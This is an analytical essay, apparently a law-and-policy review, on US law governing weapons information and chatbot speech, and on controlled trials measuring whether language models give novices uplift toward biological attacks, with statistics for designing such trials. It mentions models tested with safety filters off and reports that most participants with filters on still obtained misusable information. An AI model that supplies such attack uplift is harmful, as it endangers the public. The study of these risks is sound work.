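In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court gave firmer support to the idea that a compilation can differ from its parts. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, a businessman whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. Most entries in such a record are public in courthouses and police stations, so the journalists argued that Medico had no privacy left to protect.

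The justices disagreed because they saw a vast difference between records that someone might find after a diligent search across the country and a computerized summary held in one place. Scattered records have what the Court called "practical obscurity", and the FBI could withhold the summary to preserve it.

The decision is binding, but on the narrower question of when the government can withhold records. The Freedom of Information Act lets it withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without justification. Nobody was accused of anything, so no mental state was at issue, and the ruling doesn't allow the government to punish a journalist who compiles the same record from courthouse files. A state could cite the case on what "substantially similar form" means, but not to justify penalizing the person who compiles the information.

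### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Congress has made some weapons instruction a crime, in section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code. The idea dates from 1995, when someone posted bomb instructions online within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing. It covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical weapons. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the prosecution must prove one of two mental states:

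- The defendant intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The defendant knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and an organization can be fined up to $500,000.

Congress adopted this wording after the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) studied an earlier proposal. The department advised that the First Amendment would not allow a conviction merely because crime was a foreseeable result of publishing, so "intent" had to mean an actual purpose. Encyclopedia publishers, the military and explosives makers can all foresee that some reader will misuse what they publish.

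A developer that sells a chatbot to the public almost certainly doesn't have that purpose. It could more plausibly know what a particular user intends. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to poison commuters, and the chatbot helps him. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, but it is unsettled whether they would also attribute to it the contents of a message that only software has processed. If a safety employee reads the conversation and leaves the account open, and the chatbot keeps helping, the prosecution has a much stronger case.

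Refusing to read flagged conversations would be a poor way for a company to limit its legal risk. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. But a company that has merely failed to build a monitoring system probably doesn't meet that test.

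Section 842(p) does not require uplift. A defendant with the required intent or knowledge can be guilty for passing on a page from a library book that the recipient had already read. The Department of Justice explained this with the example of a bank robbery, in which someone who hands over the bank's blueprints to help the robbers is an accomplice even if the blueprints came from city hall. A developer with neither the intent nor the knowledge commits no crime under the section, even if its model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 50%.

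The department took a different view of publishing to the general public. It reasoned that if similar information is widely available elsewhere, punishing one more publisher serves little purpose, and the courts would almost certainly not allow it unless the publisher intended to facilitate crime. The same department had argued in 1979 that a synthesis of public facts could be secret. The two positions are compatible if Morland's synthesis was unlike anything else in print, whereas the bomb manuals of the 1990s repeated one another.

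### A murder manual

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a publisher that did have the required intent. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a book on how to carry out contract killings. James Perry bought it, followed many of its instructions, and murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him.

Paladin relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for advocating violence. Under *Brandenburg*, a state can punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that a murderer reads months before the crime could hardly meet that test, and the trial court ruled for Paladin.

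The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision. The judges distinguished advocating a crime from giving detailed instructions for one, and held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. The judges thought a jury could have inferred intent from the book's content and marketing even without this concession. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

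A developer would not concede intent as Paladin did, and its usage policy and safety filters would be evidence against intent. A published finding that the developer's model could significantly help attackers would show that misuse was foreseeable, but the Fourth Circuit said that foreseeability alone might not be enough. *Rice* would pose the greatest legal risk to someone who removed a model's safeguards and advertised it to criminals. The judges also didn't ask how much worse Perry would have done without the book, which is a question about causation after an attack.

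*Brandenburg* has little to do with technical help. It would matter if a chatbot urged a user to attack someone, but the state would then need to show that someone aimed to incite the attack. That would be hard to show of a developer that had trained its model to refuse such conversations.

### The exemption for published information in export controls

Export controls come closest to regulating weapons information regardless of motive. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a license to give a foreigner technology for making certain listed items, which include some dangerous pathogens and chemical equipment. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent or knowledge, while a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. A developer could therefore face a civil penalty if its chatbot gave controlled technology to a user abroad, even by accident.

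The regulations exempt information that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as in libraries or on open websites. A developer would argue that a model trained on public text produces only published information. The government could answer that nobody had published that particular combination of information. This would raise the same dispute as in *Progressive*, with no clear rule to settle it.

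The exemption does not cover files for producing a gun's frame or receiver that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Those files stay under control even after someone posts them online, although a person could read about the same part in a published manual without a license. Regulators thus accepted that information can be public in one form and still need control in a form that leaves the user less to do, and a drafter might handle form the same way.

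Otherwise the exemption rewards the widest distribution. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published ones, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Of two equally capable models, the rule would have exempted the one that anyone could download and nobody could withdraw. Exempting published models may make sense in a system that can't recall information once it is out, but publication is a poor guide to which model gives attackers more uplift.

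Courts have sometimes added a mental-state requirement when applying export controls to pure information. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit read the rules on military technical data narrowly to protect speech. If the information also had peaceful uses, an exporter violated them only if it knew or had reason to know that the recipient intended a prohibited use. A developer with millions of anonymous users would rarely have that knowledge.

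### Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech

These cases involved human authors or companies that chose what to send. It is less clear that the First Amendment protects text that a model generates.

Supporters of protection rely mainly on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. By the same logic, a student could have a right to receive a chatbot's explanation of virology even if the chatbot has no right to give it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court also said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Developers can also argue that they shape a model's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine.

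Opponents reply that no human chooses the words or even knows what they will be. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, Justice Barrett similarly questioned whether any person with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its content decisions to an AI tool. The argument based on readers' rights doesn't need a human speaker, so it avoids this objection and is the better argument for developers.

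It also avoids the risks of calling a chatbot's answers the company's own speech. A company that does so looks like Paladin, the publisher of the instructions, and would find it harder to claim the federal immunity that websites have for content that other people provide.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model qualify. She left most of the claims in place. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

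Other rulings have not settled the question. Two days before *Garcia*, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false ChatGPT answer under ordinary defamation law, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive AI-generated election content in a case brought by a maker of political parodies. That decision protected a person who had used AI to express himself, so it offers little guidance on answers that no person wrote. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech in their own right.

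### Forbidding publication and requiring precautions

Warren's order blocked publication of a particular text. The state laws on frontier models impose duties on developers but don't forbid any text, so a developer can't defeat them just by arguing that courts rarely allow prior restraints.

Requiring developers to run tests raises the fewest speech problems, because it doesn't stop anyone from saying or reading anything. Requiring them to publish the results does compel speech. The Supreme Court allows states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's services (*Zauderer*, 1985), but the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A report that 8 of 100 novices succeeded with the model resembles a product test result. Stating that the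 model poses a "material" risk takes more judgment, so a developer could more easily call it a compelled opinion.

Mandatory safeguards are the hardest case. A law requiring models to refuse certain biology questions would restrict information because of its content, so the state would need a very strong justification if the answers were protected speech. Requiring identity checks for the riskiest capabilities would still burden speech, but legitimate researchers could get the information.

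The state could also argue that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted this for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction fits uplift poorly, because the danger often lies in the information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. The court accepted, however, that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot that diagnoses a user's failed experiment is arguably closer to the chart, while one that summarizes a textbook is closer to the encyclopedia.

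### What *Progressive* contributes to a test of uplift

Warren made several of the choices that an uplift threshold requires, although he wasn't trying to write one. The actor he considered was a medium-sized country without a hydrogen bomb, the baseline was the public literature, and the task was building the bomb. He described the gain as time saved, finding that publication "could materially reduce the time required" by certain countries to build one.

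Warren didn't estimate how much time the article could save. If a country would have needed ten years without the article and nine with it, it would have worked about 1.1 times as fast, and the opinion doesn't indicate whether that is material. "Could" is also a low level of certainty. Warren accepted it because he thought the worst outcome was so terrible, but the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any information about weapons of mass destruction. A legislature may reason that way when it requires precautions, but a court can't if it has to find that uplift is more likely than not.

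No one tested the claim either. Warren decided on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined, and declined to appoint his own panel because he expected it only to add more opinions. There was some rough evidence. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design. None had succeeded, but Morland, with much less scientific training, apparently had. The students' failures suggest that the public material was hard to use, while Morland's success shows that a determined amateur could use it, at least with the help of interviews. Neither result measures how much the article would have sped up a government weapons program.

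A state can therefore cite *Progressive* to argue that selecting and combining public information may give real help, and *Reporters Committee* for the more general point that a compilation can differ from its scattered sources. To show how much a particular model helps, the state would need measurements of people working with and without the model.

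## What the biological uplift trials did and found

The first two controlled trials of biological uplift were published in January 2024, and neither showed a significant effect. In RAND's trial, 36 people in teams of three spent up to 80 hours each planning biological attacks on paper. Some teams had only the web, while others also had one of two language models. Experts graded plans made with one model slightly higher than the web-only plans, and plans made with the other slightly lower. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

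In February 2026 two research groups published more ambitious studies of novices, with seemingly contradictory results. Novices with language models did about as well as those without them in a laboratory, but were about four times as accurate as those without them when working at a computer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial, which is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so these "novices" were new to the laboratory but often not to biology.

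All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the web and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For the other 76, the internet-only arm, the researchers blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results, as well as email and messaging so that they could not ask other people for help. Between June and August 2025, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

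There were five tasks. The researchers treated three of them as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and registered success at all three as their main outcome before the trial began. Active Site published these success rates in its own summary of the trial:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
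| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that can't replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances to a 2.6-fold increase. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the group using them would do at least this well about 76% of the time by chance.

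The clearest sign of help was in growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. More of them also succeeded, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (P = 0.025). But this is weaker evidence, because excluding people who quit can undo some of the balance created by random assignment.

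The main outcome probably depended on a few unusually able people. If success at each task were independent of the others, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the group with models and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but this also suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything. If random assignment had put one or two of them in the other group, the risk ratio could easily have been above 1.

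Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after the main comparison was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

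The group with models also tended to get further within tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. These comparisons are not independent, since someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but the trial was too small to measure a modest one precisely.

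Many specialists had expected novices to do better on their own and models to help them more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts averaged 27% success with models and 12% without.

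An opposing lawyer might raise two details of how the trial was run. After the trial, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied limited how much anyone could make. They did not yet know which results came from which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favor either one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, also helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Funders commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

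### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested a larger effect, but it had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task using harmless bacteria. Five had the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the web. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still split four successes at least this unevenly about half the time.

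After a second attempt, four of five in the group with the model had succeeded. The researchers report three of five for the control group, although its one success on the first attempt and one on the second add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and conclude that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, since hardly anyone in either group completed its core tasks.

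### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biological problems that required no laboratory work. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each, for up to 13 hours. Each worked either with models or without.

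Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the web, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is just above the high end of the laboratory trial's interval. Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with models scored higher than those experts on three of the four.

Novices with models outscored experts on one widely used test of practical virology, but still got most of it wrong. The novices averaged 28% and the experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and answered only parts of the test.

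The study's design also has weaknesses. Some participants had already evaluated language models or written prompts for them, which makes them better than average at getting useful answers. A few found questions from two of the sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those sets. But on the longer virology problems, the researchers gave every participant a scientific paper containing much of the relevant information, which probably reduced the models' advantage because the control group didn't have to find the paper. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but the exact ratio depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose and on the few people who answered most of them.

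Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues left the developers' safety filters on. Nearly 90% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, so a developer can't easily dismiss the result by arguing that its safeguards would have blocked the help.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

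The group using Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% on average, 2.53 times the control group's score of about 25%. Zhang and colleagues note that this trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. The groups were so small that the trial would be weak evidence on its own.

Anthropic later tested people with more training. In a virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic scenario. Experts with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

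The ratio was 1.73 for Mythos Preview and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. These are ratios between quality scores from different trials, so the lower figure doesn't show that uplift fell.

These trials cover the experts whom the February studies left out, but they tested only written work. A biologist who writes a better protocol with Claude may be more likely to succeed in the laboratory, or the graders may be rewarding details that would matter little there. To find out, researchers would have to give the protocols to people and see who could carry them out.

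### Why the computer and laboratory results diverge

The two February studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain why their results differed. The usual explanation is that novices lack tacit skill, which people learn by practicing and watching others, so they may do a task badly even when they know exactly what to do.

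But tacit skill can't explain the difference by itself. If the same share of people in each group who work out the right approach then fail through clumsiness, both success rates fall but the risk ratio stays the same, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack. So if models had helped novices work out what to do as much in the laboratory as at the computer, the ratio should have stayed near 4, unless chance hid the effect.

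The models may have added less partly because the web is more useful for learning laboratory work than for answering difficult exam questions. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio of the two groups' success rates could not have exceeded about 1.8.

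Novices also struggled to recognize bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might notice the mistake or ask a better question. A wrong answer can ruin several days of work in a laboratory, whereas on a multiple-choice test it affects only one question. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

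Some participants may also have used the models poorly. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose the problem. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. This is weak evidence about whether skill with the models mattered, since people may ask more questions when their experiments are going badly.

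Even at the computer, people did not get as much from the models as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that an uplift trial measures the combined effect of a model's capabilities and people's ability to use it.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of what had gone wrong at Active Site. They examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task, the only one in which the group with models had done worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could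 do entirely at a computer.

Sixty participants with models requested materials. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which ones each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong materials and another 4 had used the wrong method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 appeared to have chosen correctly but only 12 of those succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials.

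That left 29 people who could have succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding. More than half of the people who made the right choices still failed, so manual skill mattered too.

If the other 31 people had also made the right choices and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people in the group with models would have completed the task. That is 32%, about 1.8 times the internet group's 18%. This is a rough estimate, and the real gain would probably have been smaller, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory.

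Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. They expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. However, uplift also depends on what participants would have done with the better advice, which cannot be determined from the old transcripts. A court should not treat the 2025 result as evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

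### The trials compared

The table lists the trials in order of publication. The ratios for written plans compare average scores, not people's chances of success.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result with the model, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in teams | Web alone | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Web alone | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 (biologists) and 0.25 (students); not significant |
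| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet resources | Written acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Internet alone | Written virology protocol | 1.97 times the score |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 laboratory novices | Internet without AI | Three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 succeeded, compared with 1 of 5, on the first attempt |
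| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 laboratory novices | Internet without AI | Three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% compared with 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). Pooled estimate for a typical task: 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Internet alone | Written plans | Average score 0.64 compared with 0.37 |

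All the laboratory results come from novices. No public trial appears to have measured how much a language model helps biology graduates, experienced researchers or well-resourced teams in a physical laboratory. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and such studies need stricter oversight. The gap matters because people who already have laboratory skills are the most likely to turn better advice into success.

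Laboratory trials have also lagged behind model releases. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks of the trial, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little. Anthropic did test Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, but on written work, and it ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5. Reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to do more evaluations with human participants.

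Some newer studies have no human participants. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialized biology software. Many scored about 80% on general questions about which tool to use, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret experimental data. Both studies help show what a model can do, but neither measures uplift.

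## How large a trial must be to settle the question

Researchers may mistake luck for uplift (a false positive) or miss uplift that exists (a false negative). The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false positive they accept if the model makes no difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting uplift of a given size if it exists. With 80% power, they would miss uplift of that size one time in five.

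Suppose the true success rates in the hypothetical trial with 100 people per group were 4% without the model and 8% with it. The trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. A developer whose model doubled novices' chances of success could therefore run it and, most of the time, truthfully report no significant difference.

### The sample-size formula

Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

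n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The value of a depends on the significance level, and b depends on the power. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which looks for an effect in either direction, a is 1.96, b is 0.84, and (a + b)² is about 7.85. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed all three core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, researchers would need:

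n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 318

That is about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. If only 1% succeeded without the model, detecting a doubling to 2% would take far more:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,315

In both cases, researchers should expect just over 20 successes without the model and twice as many with it. The number of successes largely determines how precisely they can estimate a ratio, so the rarer success is, the more people they must recruit. Active Site's trial produced five successes without models and four with them.

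The outcome that matters most to a legislature, a completed attack, is the hardest to test because it is rarer than the completion of any one step. In the earlier five-step example, the model raised a novice's chance of completing one step from 25% to 95%, and of completing the whole attack from about 0.1% to 0.4%. Detecting the first change would take about ten people per group, while detecting the second would take more than 4,000 per group.

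Stricter standards of evidence increase these numbers. The table uses the same formula to show roughly how many people each group needs at the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want and at the 0.5% significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims.

| Change to detect | 5% level, 80% power | 5% level, 95% power | 0.5% level, 80% power |
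|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% to 13.2% (doubling) | 320 | 530 | 540 |
| 6.6% to 33% (fivefold) | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% to 2% (doubling) | 2,300 | 3,800 | 3,900 |
| 1% to 5% (fivefold) | 280 | 470 | 480 |

The two proposals need almost the same number of people, although they guard against opposite errors. The size of the gain affects that number much more than the choice of proposal does. If a legislature set its threshold at a fivefold ratio, trials would be fairly cheap but would often miss a model that doubled or tripled an attacker's chances.

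### What Active Site's null result excludes

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the arm with models to complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power in a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only improvement. They assumed that 53% of the internet-only arm would grow cells, and 55% did. But they also assumed that 58.5% of that arm would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did.

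Using the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet-only arm, Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and an odds ratio of 3 would raise it to about 17.5%. The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling of the success rate almost two times in three.

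Low power also makes statistically significant results likely to exaggerate the effect. With five successes in the internet-only group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio had been 2, a significant result would probably have overstated it.

The null result still makes a fivefold gain very unlikely for these participants, models and tasks, because the 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the risk difference between about −10 and +7 percentage points. That range excludes the gain of almost 22 points the researchers had planned for and the 15 points forecasters had expected on average. The results don't exclude a doubling of the success rate, or five more successes in every 100 attempts.

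Researchers can also use the result to plan later trials, although the 6.6% figure is uncertain. With five successes among 76 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate could need from about 120 to 800 people per group, depending on the true rate.

### Getting more evidence from each participant

One way to make a trial smaller is to measure intermediate milestones, which more people reach. With about 76 people per group, a one-sided test has 80% power to detect a rise from 55% to about 74% in the share who succeed in growing cells. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance, and the group with models did better on all of them except the one for producing the virus. Most of the milestones came late in the tasks, so they gave little information about people who stalled early. The later breakdown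 into 22 steps was more informative. But someone who gets halfway through a task has not made a virus, so a court would need a reason to believe that helping more people reach a milestone leads to more completed attacks.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small Los Alamos pilot, recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. On the first attempt in their trial, only one person in the control group and three in the group with the model reached the third day's work. Fresh materials at the start of each day would have let all ten attempt it. A segmented trial tests everyone on every skill, but it doesn't measure how often one person can complete the whole sequence.

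Expert scores also provide information about every participant, including those whose plans would fail. Gupta and colleagues used expert scores to compare attack plans written by 527 people, and could test for modest differences in quality with about 45 people in most groups. But the scores measure experts' opinions, since nobody carried out the plans.

Pooling goes further by combining results across tasks. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model assumes that each participant has a general level of skill and that language models help by related amounts on different tasks, so success at growing cells affects the estimate for producing a virus. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, while the raw figure was 0.79. On a ratio scale, this interval is about half as wide as the original, a gain in precision that would ordinarily take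 about four times as many participants. But the extra precision depends on assuming that the tasks are related, and an opposing expert could argue that help with growing cells reveals little about help with assembling DNA.

### Many tests and one chance of error

Measuring more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and the model has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25% level. Detecting the doubling from 6.6% would then take about 600 people per group instead of 320.

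Gupta and colleagues applied this correction to their many measures and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. They would report results with and without the correction, which gives readers more information but leaves a regulator to decide which result to use.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing across their four secondary outcomes, because each measured a different laboratory skill. None of the four results was significant in the full group, so a correction would make little difference there. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells had a P value of 0.025, which is above the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four tests would set.

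Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their chosen outcomes and planned analysis before seeing the results, takes little effort and makes it harder to choose whichever test gives the preferred answer. It doesn't increase statistical power, though, and Active Site's registered main outcome was too rare to be informative. Researchers can still correct a plan openly, as Hong and colleagues did when they replaced their registered test with one better suited to small counts before they knew which results came from which group. Because a public plan might reveal dangerous methods, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a restricted registry and have independent experts review each design.

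### Showing that the gain is small

If a developer must show that its model is below a threshold, an ordinary significance test gives it an incentive to recruit fewer people, because a smaller trial is less likely to show a significant difference.

An equivalence test reverses this. Researchers set a bound, such as a risk ratio of 2, and must show that the true effect lies within it. A small trial fails because its confidence interval is too wide. The full version, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for non-significant results, uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For misuse uplift, only the upper bound matters.

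Active Site's result would pass with an upper bound of 3, because the whole interval lies below 3. It would fail with a bound of 2, even though the group with models had one fewer success than the internet-only group. The trial therefore can't show that the models less than doubled novices' chances of success.

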